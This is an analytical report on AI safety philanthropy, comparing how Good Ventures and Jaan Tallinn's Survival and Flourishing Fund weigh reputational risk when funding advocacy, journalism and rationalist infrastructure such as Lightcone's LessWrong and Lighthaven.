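# Reputational freedom of AI-focused donors to fund advocacy and unconventional AI safety groups

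## Why a donor's other programs affect its AI grants

Reputational latitude is a donor's freedom to make a controversial grant because it has little else that the controversy could damage. This matters in AI safety, the research and policy work that aims to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, because the field has so few donors. Most of its philanthropic money comes from Good Ventures, a foundation that also pays for malaria prevention, farm animal welfare and housing reform. A much smaller amount comes from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who gives mostly to reduce the risks of AI. Good Ventures has declined some AI grants partly because of the non-financial burdens they bring. Whether a donor like Tallinn can make those grants with fewer such burdens, or only appears to, depends on who is harmed when a grant goes wrong.

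### The two donors

Good Ventures is a multi-cause foundation, meaning it has large programs in several unrelated causes. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna have given away more than $5 billion through it, according to *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Stanford PACS's interview with Tuna. The foundation has no staff and relies on Coefficient Giving to research causes and recommend most of its grants. Tuna chairs Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025.

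Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion across all causes in 2025, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, according to chief executive Alexander Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Its public listings for the year show 226 AI safety grants worth about $400 million, roughly two fifths of the money it directed. This share is approximate because the listings omit some grants and the $400 million includes a general fund for global catastrophic risks.

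Forecasts for 2026 are hard to reconcile. In March, Berger warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year. In May, a Coefficient Giving grantmaker expected about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures alone (*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, 2026). By September, Berger expected to give away $2 billion in total, about half of it to global health charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell (TNW, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, 2026). If both the $1 billion for AI and the $1 billion for GiveWell's charities were right, almost nothing would remain for farm animals, housing, science or biosecurity, so the AI figure is best read as an upper estimate.

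Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving have also increased their health commitment, to $4.5 billion for GiveWell's recommendations from 2026 through 2028 (Reid, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, 2026).

Tallinn is a concentrated donor, meaning he gives mainly to one cause. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) runs grant rounds for him in which outside evaluators score applicants and software converts the scores into grant amounts. SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $34.33 million in recommendations, with Tallinn as the only funder. About $29.4 million, or 86%, went to AI, though the share could be anywhere from 82% to 89% because several grantees do more than one kind of work. Biosecurity received $2.6 million, and the rest went to various causes including forecasting and longevity. For 2026, SFF planned to distribute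 between $20 million and $40 million, including small rounds for climate change and animal welfare.

| | Good Ventures, with Coefficient Giving | Tallinn, with SFF |
|---|---|---|
| All giving in 2025 | over $1 billion | $34.3 million |
| AI safety giving in 2025 | about $400 million | about $29 million |
| AI share of 2025 giving | about 40% | about 86% |
| Expected in 2026 | up to about $1 billion for AI | $20–40 million for all causes |
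| Staff | about 70 on AI safety | about 8 |

In November 2025 Coefficient Giving awarded $36.6 million to Redwood Research, a group that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, according to TNW. That grant exceeds the total SFF recommended in its 2025 round. The main AI safety funders together gave roughly $550 million that year, with some double counting, so SFF supplied about 6% of the money. If the forecasts hold, its share will fall below 2% in 2026 as newer funders such as the OpenAI Foundation begin to give. Tallinn's importance to the field would therefore have to come from funding things that larger donors do not fund, rather than from the amount he gives.

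Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that the fortunes of both Tallinn and Moskovitz depend heavily on AI, so that a crash in the industry would shrink both budgets at once. The donors differ in what other programs a controversy could affect.

### Advocacy, communications and rationalist infrastructure

Three kinds of group come up repeatedly in disputes over what a large foundation can support without damaging its reputation. SFF's 2025 grantees include all three.

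AI policy advocates try to get particular policies adopted by lobbying, drafting bills or running public campaigns, whereas policy researchers may inform a law without promoting it. SFF recommended $772,000 for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and $516,000 for Encode, two American advocacy groups.

Communications groups try to change what the public, the press or officials know and believe about AI. Some train or pay journalists, while others publish scenarios or build demonstrations of what AI systems can do. SFF recommended $783,000 for the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. Tani (2026) reported in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* that a Silicon Valley nonprofit close to the AI safety movement is paying for AI coverage on a larger scale.

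Rationalist infrastructure means the websites, venues and support organizations of the rationalist community, a network that focuses on clear reasoning and took up AI risk early. Lightcone Infrastructure runs the two best-known examples, the discussion site LessWrong and the event venue Lighthaven. On the website of Lightcone Commons, its newer grantmaking platform, Lightcone calls what it builds "opinionatedly neutral", meaning that people who strongly disagree can use it. SFF recommended $1.3 million for Lightcone in 2025.

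Each of these activities gives people reasons to be angry with a donor, though none is improper and Coefficient Giving itself supports some policy and journalism work. An advocacy group makes enemies of people who oppose its bill. A donor who pays for journalism can be accused of buying coverage. Funders of a forum or venue can be blamed for the opinions of people they neither chose nor employ.

### How a controversy reaches the other programs

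The argument that AI-focused donors have more latitude starts from the harm that one controversial grant can do to a donor's unrelated programs. When a grantee does something that part of the public finds objectionable, journalists or political opponents look up who paid for it, and the story becomes about the donor. A company negotiating with an animal welfare group over the treatment of hens may then become wary of the group's funder. A legislator who welcomed a housing group may stop returning calls, or another philanthropist may decide to give elsewhere. Even if nobody outside reacts, the donor's senior staff may spend weeks answering questions instead of finding grants.

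Reputational spillover is the harm that a controversy over one grant does to the donor's other programs, to other donors or to the whole field. A donor concentrated on AI has no hen welfare campaign or housing program to protect. On this argument, it can judge an AI grant by its effect on AI safety, while a multi-cause foundation must also consider the risk to everything else it supports.

There is some evidence that a funder can take on the reputation of a movement it is associated with. Coefficient Giving's founders and early staff sympathized with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. According to TNW, that sympathy put the organization years ahead on AI safety and also made it a target. Berger has conceded that the movement's name carries "a lot of baggage". This evidence does not show that a malaria or housing program achieved less because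 of the association, which is the most important step in the argument.

Some programs are also more exposed than others. A dispute over an AI lobbying group would probably not stop many mosquito nets from arriving, because buying them through an established charity requires money and logistics. But two of the achievements that Berger's letter lists, new housing laws in New York and California and corporate pledges on farm animals, depended on persuading people who could have refused. The dollar size of a foundation's other programs therefore overstates what is at risk, and a small program that works through politics may be more vulnerable than a very large one that buys medicine.

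Other donors can also influence a funder's AI grants. As more people give through Coefficient Giving, more people can object to what it recommends. Berger expects this to create a "temptation toward increased risk aversion and caution". In the letter, Berger calls this temptation natural and somewhat appropriate, but also wants to keep making bets that seem weird.

In the Stanford PACS interview, Tuna describes the freedom to take risks as one of philanthropy's most underused advantages, since foundations don't answer to voters or shareholders, and extends that freedom to work that lacks wide appeal. Most of Tuna's examples, though, concern the risk that a grant achieves nothing. A failed vaccine project loses the money spent on it, but a scandal can cost a foundation many times the size of the grant, so a donor may reasonably welcome the first kind of risk while avoiding the second.

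### A worked example

The arithmetic is simple enough to set out, using invented numbers. Suppose a donor considers a grant with cost *C* and direct value *V*. The grant has a probability *p* of causing a scandal, and a scandal would make programs worth *B* less effective by a fraction *d*. The expected net value of the grant is then:

*V* − *C* − (*p* × *d* × *B*)

Suppose a $1 million grant would do $1.5 million worth of good, but carries a 2% chance of a scandal that would make the donor's other programs 5% less effective. A foundation with $1 billion of other programs would lose $50 million in value from the scandal, so its expected loss is $1 million. Adding that to the price of the grant gives a total of $2 million, which is $0.5 million more than the good it does, so the foundation should decline it. A donor with no other programs has no such expected loss, so the same grant does $0.5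 million more good than it costs.

Both donors here agree about the group's quality and the chance of trouble, and they value each outcome the same way. If the foundation refuses the group and the concentrated donor funds it, that need not mean the foundation has a low opinion of the group or the concentrated donor has better judgment or more courage.

With these numbers, the decision changes from yes to no when the other programs reach $500 million. Tallinn gave about $5 million outside AI through SFF in 2025, for which the expected loss would be only $5,000. The result is just as sensitive to the chance of a scandal. If the foundation put that chance at 0.5% instead of 2%, its expected loss would drop to $250,000 and it should make the grant. Nobody has good measurements of *p* or *d* for real grants, so two careful people at the same foundation could reach opposite decisions without either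 making an arithmetic error. A grantmaker who dislikes an applicant for other reasons can also choose a probability that justifies saying no.

### When the damage falls on others

Now suppose the scandal harms the whole AI safety field, not just the donor's own programs, because legislators or journalists stop trusting anyone connected with the subject. If the field's work is worth $1 billion and the other invented numbers stay the same, the expected loss is again $1 million, whichever donor makes the grant. If both donors count this harm, the grant's expected harm exceeds its expected benefit by $0.5 million for each of them, so even the concentrated donor has no latitude to make it.

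The donor can still make the grant by leaving the harm out of its calculation. That would be a strange choice for a donor that gives to make AI safer, since the harm falls on the field doing that work. But the mistake is easy to make, because the benefit appears in the grantee's annual report, while the harm is spread over dozens of organizations. Other people fund most of these organizations, and none of them may ever learn that the grant was the reason a meeting was cancelled.

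Outsiders may also fail to distinguish between AI safety donors, in which case a scandal at a group that only Tallinn supports might hurt Good Ventures' housing or animal work. On the example's figures, Tallinn would gain $0.5 million while Good Ventures bore an expected loss of $1 million. Latitude is thus partly real, to the extent that a controversy stays with the donor who paid, and partly a loss passed to others.

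The number of donors matters as well as their type. Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, argues for several large funders instead of a single dominant one, and treats the unilateralist's curse as perhaps the most worrying objection. The curse is that a harmful project is more likely to go ahead when any one of several independent actors can launch it, because the most optimistic of them decides. Suppose each funder has a 10% chance of mistaking a particular harmful project for a good one. If funders judge independently, the project's chance of getting money is 10% with one funder, 41% with five, and 79% with fifteen.

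By the same mathematics, having more funders helps good projects. If each funder has a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting a valuable group, two independent funders will both reject it only 9% of the time. More donors therefore mean fewer missed opportunities but more bad grants, and which effect matters more depends on how much harm a bad grant can do. Lewars answers the objection by noting that the field would have perhaps fifteen large funders at most, and that funders who compare notes avoid much of the curse. On this view, a lone funder has no peers to talk it out of an error. Lewars runs an advisory firm for major donors and acknowledges the conflict of interest. The reply is still persuasive, but only if funders do talk to one another and are willing to be dissuaded.

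Lewars also warns that when one organization supplies most of a field's money, a scandal there threatens everyone it supports. A concentrated donor with a separate reputation could then keep some grantees operating. So a donor's independence can spread a controversy to people who had no part in it, but it can also limit the damage from a controversy at the largest funder.

### Coefficient Giving's case for more funders

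Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, agrees that the field needs other funders. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) gives several reasons, the most relevant being that Good Ventures chooses not to pursue some outstanding opportunities. The paper gives the example of conservative groups that might do useful work on AI policy but "may not be a good fit for Good Ventures". The paper does not explain why they may be a poor fit. The reason could be fear of controversy, a political preference, or a judgment that the groups would do better without the money.

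Another part of the same argument supports that last reading. Coefficient Giving observes that in policy work, the source of funding affects what it can achieve. A right-of-center group benefits from having recognizably right-of-center funders, and a group working on European policy benefits from European ones. Here the donor's reputation can harm the grantee. Tallinn's money may help such a group simply because it doesn't come from Good Ventures, even if Tallinn is no more tolerant of controversy.

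Many grantees also want only a minority of their funds to come from any single source, which creates an informal match for outside donations. If a group will take up to half its budget from Good Ventures, each dollar it raises elsewhere lets it accept one more from Good Ventures. With a 40% limit, each outside dollar would let it accept about 67 cents more. Donations to groups that Good Ventures won't fund at all get no such match, so the case for an outside donor to support one depends on the group being valuable and short of money.

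Coefficient Giving admits to blind spots too. It was slow to act on the growing value of technical safety research, and it is glad that a smaller fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, was already making grants in that area. It also argues that AI safety is short of money overall, estimating that philanthropists spent about twenty times as much on climate change in 2023 as on AI safety in 2024.

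From this it concludes that it can usually recommend grants to outside donors that are two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. The figure is an internal estimate from an organization that advises more than 20 such donors and wants to advise more. It also combines the gains from scope, matching, fresh judgment and scarcity, so it doesn't isolate the value of reputational latitude. Still, a dominant funder's concession that its own next dollar does less good than another donor's is fairly strong evidence that it leaves valuable work unfunded.

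### Telling latitude apart from other explanations

To tell whether a donor's latitude mattered in a particular case, one has to know who declined to fund the group and why. A shortage of Coefficient Giving money proves little by itself, because it can have causes unrelated to reputation. In the comments on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, someone who has served as an SFF evaluator named five organizations that could each absorb another $10 million, and asked why they still had funding gaps if Coefficient Giving had money to spare. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that a group might be seeking other donors on purpose, have worthwhile plans that fell below the funder's bar, have discovered a need soon after its last grant, or be waiting for someone to review its application.

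The two donors have also funded some of the same groups. SFF's 2025 grantees include the RAND Corporation and MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and Coefficient Giving lists both as groups it has supported. A grant from Tallinn is evidence of reputational freedom only if Good Ventures was unwilling to fund the work and reputation was a substantial part of the reason.

It then matters who paid instead. If a donor with many other interests filled the gap, a focus on AI was not what made the grant possible. If nobody did, AI-focused donors may have been free to make the grant but not used that freedom. What happened afterward, to the grantee and in public, also matters. A lack of controversy suggests that the original fear was too high, though one such outcome is weak evidence about a 2% risk. If there was harm, the hardest thing to establish is whether it fell on the donor, the grantee,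 Good Ventures' other programs, or AI safety groups that had no say in the grant.

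## Good Ventures leaves some areas in 2024 and partly returns in 2025

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced it would stop funding a handful of small areas within its larger programs. Donors rarely explain their refusals in public, but Moskovitz then answered critics at length on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for the movement. His answers are direct evidence of why a foundation that funds many causes turns away work its own advisers want to support.

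### What Good Ventures dropped

Good Ventures said the areas it was leaving made up less than 5% of its annual grants and less than 10% of any one program. It expected to keep increasing its giving in fields it already supported, but by default it would not enter new causes in the near term. It explained that rapid expansion had "stretched us too thin" and that its leaders wanted fewer strategies, ones they believed in and had time for. The foundation said it was not judging the value of the grantees' work and was very likely passing up significant opportunities.

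Five percent of Good Ventures' giving is a lot of money for a smaller donor. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, later estimated that the foundation gave about $600 million a year on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. Five percent of that would be at most about $30 million a year, not much less than SFF's whole 2025 round. Tallinn could not have replaced everything Good Ventures stopped funding without dropping most of his own grantees, although part of that money had nothing to do with AI.

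Neither organization published a full list of the areas. Berger named one, research on digital minds, which concerns whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally. Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore it as a new field, but Good Ventures did not plan to fund it. Participants in the forum discussion pieced together others: the welfare of wild animals, the welfare of invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, and some work on gene editing. Habryka added several rationalist community projects, including Lightcone itself, the student programs SPARC and ESPR, and community building in the Czech Republic.

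According to one reply in the discussion, the farm animal program kept its budget but moved money from shrimp and other invertebrates to other work on farm animals. Good Ventures was therefore cutting unusual work from several programs at once, including AI.

The foundation made this decision itself rather than leaving Open Philanthropy to weigh the costs and benefits. Berger told grantseekers that his staff would now need a stronger case for any grant likely to take up Good Ventures' limited time. Habryka predicted that the staff, if asked, would say they could no longer make a "non-trivial" share of their most valuable grants, and he called the change huge. Berger agreed with "non-trivial" and said that "huge" was a judgment call. This concession from the head of Open Philanthropy rules out the simplest explanation, that its staff had merely found the work to be poor.

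### Moskovitz's reasons

Moskovitz later deleted his forum account, so the site shows his comments as anonymous, alongside anonymous comments by other people. A saved copy of his profile shows several of the important comments under his name. Others are identifiable as his from the replies, where people call the writer Dustin or refer to the writer's own money.

The point he made most often was that a foundation can run short of things other than money. He listed energy, attention, stress and political influence, and called them "more finite than capital". He wrote that during the years of expansion, the money had felt almost infinite and everyone had assumed the other inputs were too.

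A shortage of attention can make a foundation reject a grant that is excellent value for money. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its leaders have 20 hours left this year and are considering two programs, each of which would take 20 hours to understand and defend. One is a $20 million program that does 10% more good per dollar than the next best use of the money, a gain worth $2 million. The other is a $1 million shrimp program that does twice as much good per dollar as the next best use, a gain worth $1 million. They should choose the larger program. This fits what Moskovitz wrote about the smaller animal areas, which each cost little but kept multiplying.

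Moskovitz decided which of these burdens to accept based on how strongly he believed in the work. His national political work made him anxious about retribution, but he continued because he believed in it. Insect welfare competed for attention with chickens, cows and pigs, and he remained unconvinced after thinking about it for a long time. He would have preferred that a donor who felt strongly about insects take over. He wrote elsewhere in the discussion that Good Ventures had chosen what to cut by looking for areas that combined low conviction with the greatest potential for pain.

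Moskovitz also felt responsible for what his money funded, whether or not anyone noticed. He no longer wanted to wake up to find that someone he loathed had been given a platform with his money. He had long deferred to other people's judgment, "until it became too much". He would rather give up potential value than remain responsible for the rationalist community, even if funding it seemed to do more good than harm on average.

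This is a moral position that expected-value calculations do not capture. In *Works in progress*, an essay on his approach to doing good, Moskovitz treats utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences, as a guide to choosing goals, but holds that duties limit how one may pursue them. A donor who thinks this way can turn down a grant he expects to do good without contradicting himself.

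Reputation was a factor in the cuts. Early in the discussion, Habryka guessed that Moskovitz and Tuna had strong views about anything that might hurt their public standing or was "weird" in a way that might impose other costs on them. Moskovitz first called this basically right, adding that the costs also fell on the effective altruism movement. He withdrew the endorsement when readers took him to mean that the cuts were about publicity. He had understood the second half of Habryka's sentence to cover costs beyond reputation, and he objected that "PR risk" was too narrow a description.

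One participant thought he had changed his story. The complaint has some basis, since his first answer was easy to read as an admission about reputation. But his broader explanation matches the original announcement, in which the foundation mentioned time, energy and belief in the work before any critic had raised publicity. His account is harder to check because he declined to explain individual decisions, saying that every detail gave people in the movement something more to attack.

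### Why an intermediary does not shield the donor

Good Ventures could in principle avoid having to answer for unusual grants by giving a large sum to an independent organization and letting it choose them. A participant suggested this, as an endowment that Good Ventures could not later control. Moskovitz replied that he had once proposed it himself, but his team had persuaded him it was naive. He wrote that people still hold the foundation responsible for whatever follows from its decisions, regardless of who made the choices in between.

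His example was Chesa Boudin, a progressive who was elected San Francisco's district attorney in 2019 and recalled in 2022. People in the city knew Moskovitz and Tuna as Boudin's supporters and largely reviled them for it. Moskovitz had not voted for Boudin, and by his account the only connection was a 2019 grant for "totally unrelated work" to a group that backed Boudin in later years. A public clarification helped a little but didn't change the story people told.

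Open Philanthropy recommended $50,000 for San Francisco Rising, a coalition of organizing groups, to support work on holding prosecutors accountable. Its criminal justice team believed the work could help the city's "recently elected prosecutor" (probably Boudin) carry out reforms. Moskovitz may have had a different grant in mind, but if he meant this one, the work was more closely connected to Boudin than he remembered, and local critics had more of a point than he acknowledged.

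Either way, a modest grant led people to associate a donor with a politician he had not voted for. The episode is good evidence that a donor can be blamed because of a grantee. It is weaker evidence that such blame harms a foundation's other programs, because Moskovitz described being disliked but did not mention any health, housing or animal project that suffered.

Habryka agreed that an endowment would leave Good Ventures exposed. He favored one anyway because it would create a second funder with its own judgment, which Moskovitz also wanted. Moskovitz said he might return to the idea if other large donors never appeared.

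They disagreed more about whether Open Philanthropy could serve other donors independently. Moskovitz hoped new donors would dilute his influence, and offered to leave the board. Habryka doubted that staff could advise a newcomer without worrying about how Moskovitz would react, and thought anyone bringing more than about $200 million should set up a separate organization. Another participant thought this was too pessimistic because many think tanks begin with one funder and build their own reputation over time. Even separate organizations may not be enough. Moskovitz recalled that having FTX as a second large donor had not protected him, because outsiders came to see him as another follower of its founder's worldview.

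### Habryka's account of a blacklist

Habryka accepted that Moskovitz could spend his money as he liked, but objected that Good Ventures had misdescribed what it was doing. When a foundation leaves a field, an organization that works in several fields can normally still get money for its other work. Habryka said this was often no longer possible, because if a group had certain ideas or associations, Good Ventures would not support its other projects either, however effective they were. He called this a blacklist of methods, associations and conclusions, and said several Open Philanthropy employees had confirmed the description to him, while allowing for exceptions where the unwelcome work was a small part of what a group did.

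Moskovitz did not really deny it. He wrote that he had started with selective cuts, but needed broader ones because he could not predict from his first impression of a grant whether he would later regret it. He could not know every grantee, and he did not trust Open Philanthropy's judgment enough to let it decide for him.

The effect on staff is the most important part of Habryka's case. He develops it in Van Nostrand and Telleen-Lawton's *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025), a podcast episode released that April. He says that Moskovitz became more concerned about his reputation between mid-2023 and early 2024, and that from then on a grant's reputational risk had to be obviously low, because Open Philanthropy's employees had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions.

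This could happen without anyone intending it. A grantmaker who considers a project safe must still guess how Moskovitz will see it, and asking him takes up some of the attention that everyone is trying to save. The grantmaker therefore turns down doubtful cases, including some that Moskovitz would have approved, and applicants who hear about the refusals stop applying. Over time, the rule in practice becomes stricter than Moskovitz's own preferences, and he doesn't find out because he never sees the proposals he would have approved.

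Moskovitz conceded much of the point. Based on Habryka's reading of how Open Philanthropy's employees felt, he accepted that his decisions were having a chilling effect. He wrote that he had not intended this and would try to reduce it.

Habryka's organization lost Good Ventures' support, and he told Moskovitz that he considered the foundation's grants as a whole to be quite bad for the world, so he is not a neutral witness. *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* warns that it is one-sided, and it ends with a reading of a written response from Open Philanthropy, which declined to record an episode of its own. Still, Habryka and Moskovitz both describe broad exclusions and a donor too short of time to consider exceptions. They disagree about whether reputation was the main motive.

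Another participant noted that most of the hostile press coverage of the movement over the previous year had concerned areas Good Ventures was keeping, especially AI risk. They thought cutting shrimp welfare was a strange choice if the aim was to avoid bad publicity. Moskovitz agreed that the attacks would continue, but thought Good Ventures would attract fewer of them by doing fewer things.

Habryka argued that the field would also lose supporters because of the cuts. He wrote that unusual research and the institutions around it had helped to attract Tallinn and two cryptocurrency founders, Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb, to causes he considered extremely important. Moskovitz doubted that these donors would have stayed away otherwise, and suspected that a different approach would have built a much larger coalition. Neither could settle the question, but if Habryka is right, some of the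 grants that embarrassed Good Ventures, the largest donor, had helped to recruit donors who might replace it.

### Conservative AI policy groups

Most of the dropped areas differ from ordinary AI safety work in both subject and reputation, so it is hard to tell why a funder would avoid them. Conservative groups working on AI policy are a better test because Good Ventures already spends heavily on AI policy. If it avoids these groups in particular, the subject can't be the reason.

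In 2024 Habryka claimed that Open Philanthropy would not fund policy work that was "even slightly right of center". He blamed Moskovitz's involvement with the Democratic Party, to which Moskovitz is a major donor. Habryka feared that this restriction would polarize the subject, because groups dependent on Good Ventures would avoid Republicans to protect their funding.

Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI governance and policy grants at Open Philanthropy, responded in November 2024 in *lukeprog's quick takes*. He called AI policy work aimed at conservative audiences urgent and neglected, and said his team regularly recommended it to several funders. A reader noticed that he had not listed Good Ventures among them. Muehlhauser confirmed that the foundation had told his team some time earlier that it did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy.

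He disputed the rest of Habryka's claim. He wrote that the boundaries were fuzzy and far from a ban on anything slightly conservative, and that Good Ventures funded plenty of work that engaged with Republicans, such as the Horizon fellowships, which place technology specialists in congressional offices of both parties. When another commenter had raised Horizon in the earlier discussion, Habryka replied that it was careful to look neutral. He guessed that its funding would be in danger if it became associated with the right but safe if it became associated with the left, though neither had happened.

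The larger disagreement was about whether Good Ventures' reluctance mattered. Muehlhauser said his team had searched for strong conservative projects for years and found only a few, and that other donors had millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, available for more. On this view, good proposals were scarce, and Good Ventures' refusal made little difference.

Habryka thought that Muehlhauser did not meet most of the people who could do the work, partly because of whom Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy had supported in the past. Habryka knew of one or two projects that did find money, and believed that Open Philanthropy had been slightly unhelpful to them. Muehlhauser guessed that his team had not thought those projects very good.

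A shortage of proposals could itself result from the funding, so it does not settle the argument. Someone deciding whether to leave a job and start a conservative AI group will consider who might fund it in three years. If potential founders think the largest donor in the field is closed to such groups, fewer of them will start one, and a grantmaker will later find that few exist. But Muehlhauser had also pointed out that most people working in AI policy were left of center, as were their contacts. That alone would make conservative founders scarce at first, whatever Good Ventures did. His open invitation to apply was a sensible remedy for both problems, if potential founders heard about it and believed it.

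Habryka and Muehlhauser also disagreed over how easily other donors could replace Good Ventures. Habryka estimated that the foundation supplied at least 95% of the money that Open Philanthropy influenced. He cited one pooled fund that raised about $20 million a year from other donors, credited Open Philanthropy with half of it, and compared that $10 million with Good Ventures' $600 million. By his count, it would take about three such funds to bring the foundation's share below 95%. Muehlhauser rejected the figure, especially for his own team, and Habryka allowed that the share might be substantially lower in AI policy, which he knew less well.

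SFF, one of the alternatives, recommended $777,000 in 2025 for the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-center technology policy group. That was about 2% of its round, and more than it recommended for the advocacy group Encode. The grant shows Tallinn was willing to support conservatives, but there is no evidence that Good Ventures had turned the group down over reputation. If Muehlhauser was right about the millions on offer, other donors might have funded the group if SFF had not.

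### The partial return

On October 1, 2025, Berger announced that Good Ventures was now open to supporting work on digital minds. It would also consider a wider range of conservative AI policy groups and a few smaller areas, including research on the long-run future, though it would decide on these case by case for now. Berger hoped to publish clearer limits later. He did not think the change was huge in practice, because Open Philanthropy was by then working with more donors and could often find money for a good project whether or not it suited Good Ventures.

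The reopening was incomplete. Berger did not mention insects, shrimp, wild animals or the rationalist community. That same year, Coefficient Giving made a case for more funders and used conservative AI policy groups as its example of work that might not suit Good Ventures.

As of late 2026, there seems to be no public count of the conservative groups Good Ventures has funded since, so the extent of the change is uncertain. The phrase "right-of-center AI policy" has also become less informative. *The AI Factions* (Gage 2026) sorts participants in American AI politics into six camps and separates "MAGA Populists" from a "Tech Right" that opposes most regulation and wants one federal law to override state laws. A donor trying to reduce AI risk could reasonably support one conservative group and refuse another, so it makes sense to decide case by case.

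Foundations are also no longer the main source of money for political fights over AI. Gage reports that AI-focused super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections, spent $72.3 million on the 2026 midterms, including $44.4 million from committees in the AI safety and populist camps. American law bars private foundations from paying for election campaigns, so this money doesn't replace grants to think tanks, but it makes any one foundation's refusal less decisive than it was in 2024.

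### What the refusals protected

The argument that AI-focused donors have more reputational freedom assumes that Good Ventures turns down AI grants because a scandal would damage its work on malaria, farm animals or housing. Moskovitz gave several other reasons, with examples.

| Moskovitz's concern | His example | What the cost falls on |
|---|---|---|
| Attention spent on work he doubts | Insect welfare | Time for other programs |
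| Paying for people or views he rejects | A platform for someone he loathes | His own conscience |
| Giving the public a false idea of AI risk | Digital minds | AI safety |
| Political retaliation | National political work | Himself and the foundation |
| Blame for what a grantee does later | Chesa Boudin | His and Tuna's reputation |

None of these examples involves a health or farm animal program losing support because of an AI grant. He came closest when he said that unusual grants had harmed the effective altruism "brand" and, he believed, made the movement less attractive to other funders. The movement includes global health and animal charities, so a damaged brand could cost them donations. All of a foundation's programs also draw on its political influence. Harm to the reputation of unrelated causes was therefore probably part of his thinking, but he never described a case of it.

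He worried more specifically that research on digital minds would harm AI safety by leading people to think the field feared conscious machines rebelling, as in the *Terminator* films, when this was only one of many ways AI could cause a catastrophe. Habryka thought the danger negligible. Another participant had educated friends who found the research bizarre, and could easily imagine a hostile article about millions spent on robots that did not yet exist. Tallinn should share this worry, whoever is right.

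Personal conviction also doesn't depend on how many causes a donor supports. A donor who gave only to AI safety but shared Moskovitz's views on responsibility would have refused many of the same groups. Moskovitz advised the rationalist community to find funders who sincerely believed in its way of doing things. Muehlhauser described Good Ventures as among the most open and flexible of the AI funders his team advised, so supporting fewer causes evidently does not guarantee fewer restrictions.

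A concentrated donor's clearest advantage is having more attention for each field. Good Ventures' leaders had to understand chicken welfare, vaccines, housing law and AI, and ran out of time for the most unconventional parts of each. Tallinn has fewer fields to follow, and outside evaluators judge the applicants for him. But delegation saves time only if the donor is willing to answer for choices he didn't make, and Moskovitz no longer was.

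The 2025 return is also harder to explain if Good Ventures left mainly to protect its other causes. It still had its health and animal programs that October, so it had about as much to protect as in 2024. A change in Moskovitz's convictions, in his available time or in Washington would better explain the return. But Berger gave no reason, and the foundation may have decided that the risk was smaller than it had thought.

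## Lightcone Infrastructure: paying for the rationalist community's website and venue

Lightcone Infrastructure kept running after Good Ventures stopped funding it, so its finances are good evidence of who pays when the largest AI safety donor leaves. Tallinn has helped in several ways, but his grants through SFF covered less of the gap than the published figure suggests. Individual donors and paying customers covered much of the rest.

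### What Lightcone runs and what it costs

Lightcone runs LessWrong and its companion site, the AI Alignment Forum, which hosts research on making AI systems do what their developers intend. In a December 2025 fundraising post, Lightcone reported that LessWrong had 4.2 million users that year, almost twice as many as the year before.

Lighthaven is a 30,000-square-foot campus in downtown Berkeley. Lightcone bought the property, then a hotel, for $16.5 million and spent another $6 million to $8 million renovating it. Outside organizations run nearly all the events there, but Lightcone runs a few, such as LessOnline, a yearly conference for bloggers.

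Lightcone does work for other groups too. It built the website for *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's widely read scenario of rapid AI progress. It also accepts donations on behalf of small projects that have no charitable status. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended about $1.2 million in grants to Lightcone on behalf of four such projects. Lightcone mostly charges these projects no fee, so their money should not count as support for Lightcone.

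In 2025 Lighthaven cost $3.6 million, including $1 million in mortgage interest, and earned $3.2 million from customers. LessWrong and the other projects cost another $1.7 million. Lightcone also had to pay $1 million in interest deferred from 2024, which left donors to cover $3.1 million in total. Lightcone needed about $2 million for 2026, and Habryka expected to shut it down and sell Lighthaven if donors gave less than $1.4 million.

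Most of the website's cost is staff. For 2025, Lightcone budgeted $120,000 for hosting and software and $1.4 million for six core employees, or about $230,000 each. Habryka expected them to spend around 65% of their time on LessWrong, which puts the site's cost at roughly $1 million a year. One reader suggested halving the salaries. Mikhail Samin, who recommends against donating, argued that LessWrong could run on much less than Lightcone spends. Keeping the archive online would be cheap, but Lightcone also has to moderate the site. New posts more than tripled in 2025, and many of them were AI-generated text that broke the site's rules.

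### How the funding changed

In 2022 Lightcone relied mainly on Open Philanthropy, SFF and the Future Fund, a grant program of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. After FTX collapsed that November, Lightcone cut its spending from about $8 million a year to about $3 million.

Open Philanthropy withdrew its funding from Lightcone in two steps. It had awarded Lightcone $4.5 million over two years (Open Philanthropy, *Lightcone Infrastructure general support*). Its next award was $2.96 million over two years (Open Philanthropy, *Lightcone Infrastructure general support 2023*, 2023). That included $2.59 million for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects, and a $370,000 "exit grant" for everything else Lightcone did.

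Open Philanthropy had therefore begun to withdraw its support before Good Ventures announced its cuts in June 2024. The growing concern about reputation that Habryka attributes to Moskovitz may have influenced the exit grant, but a judgment that the other work was less valuable would also explain it. Only the later loss of support for LessWrong clearly resulted from Good Ventures' decision.

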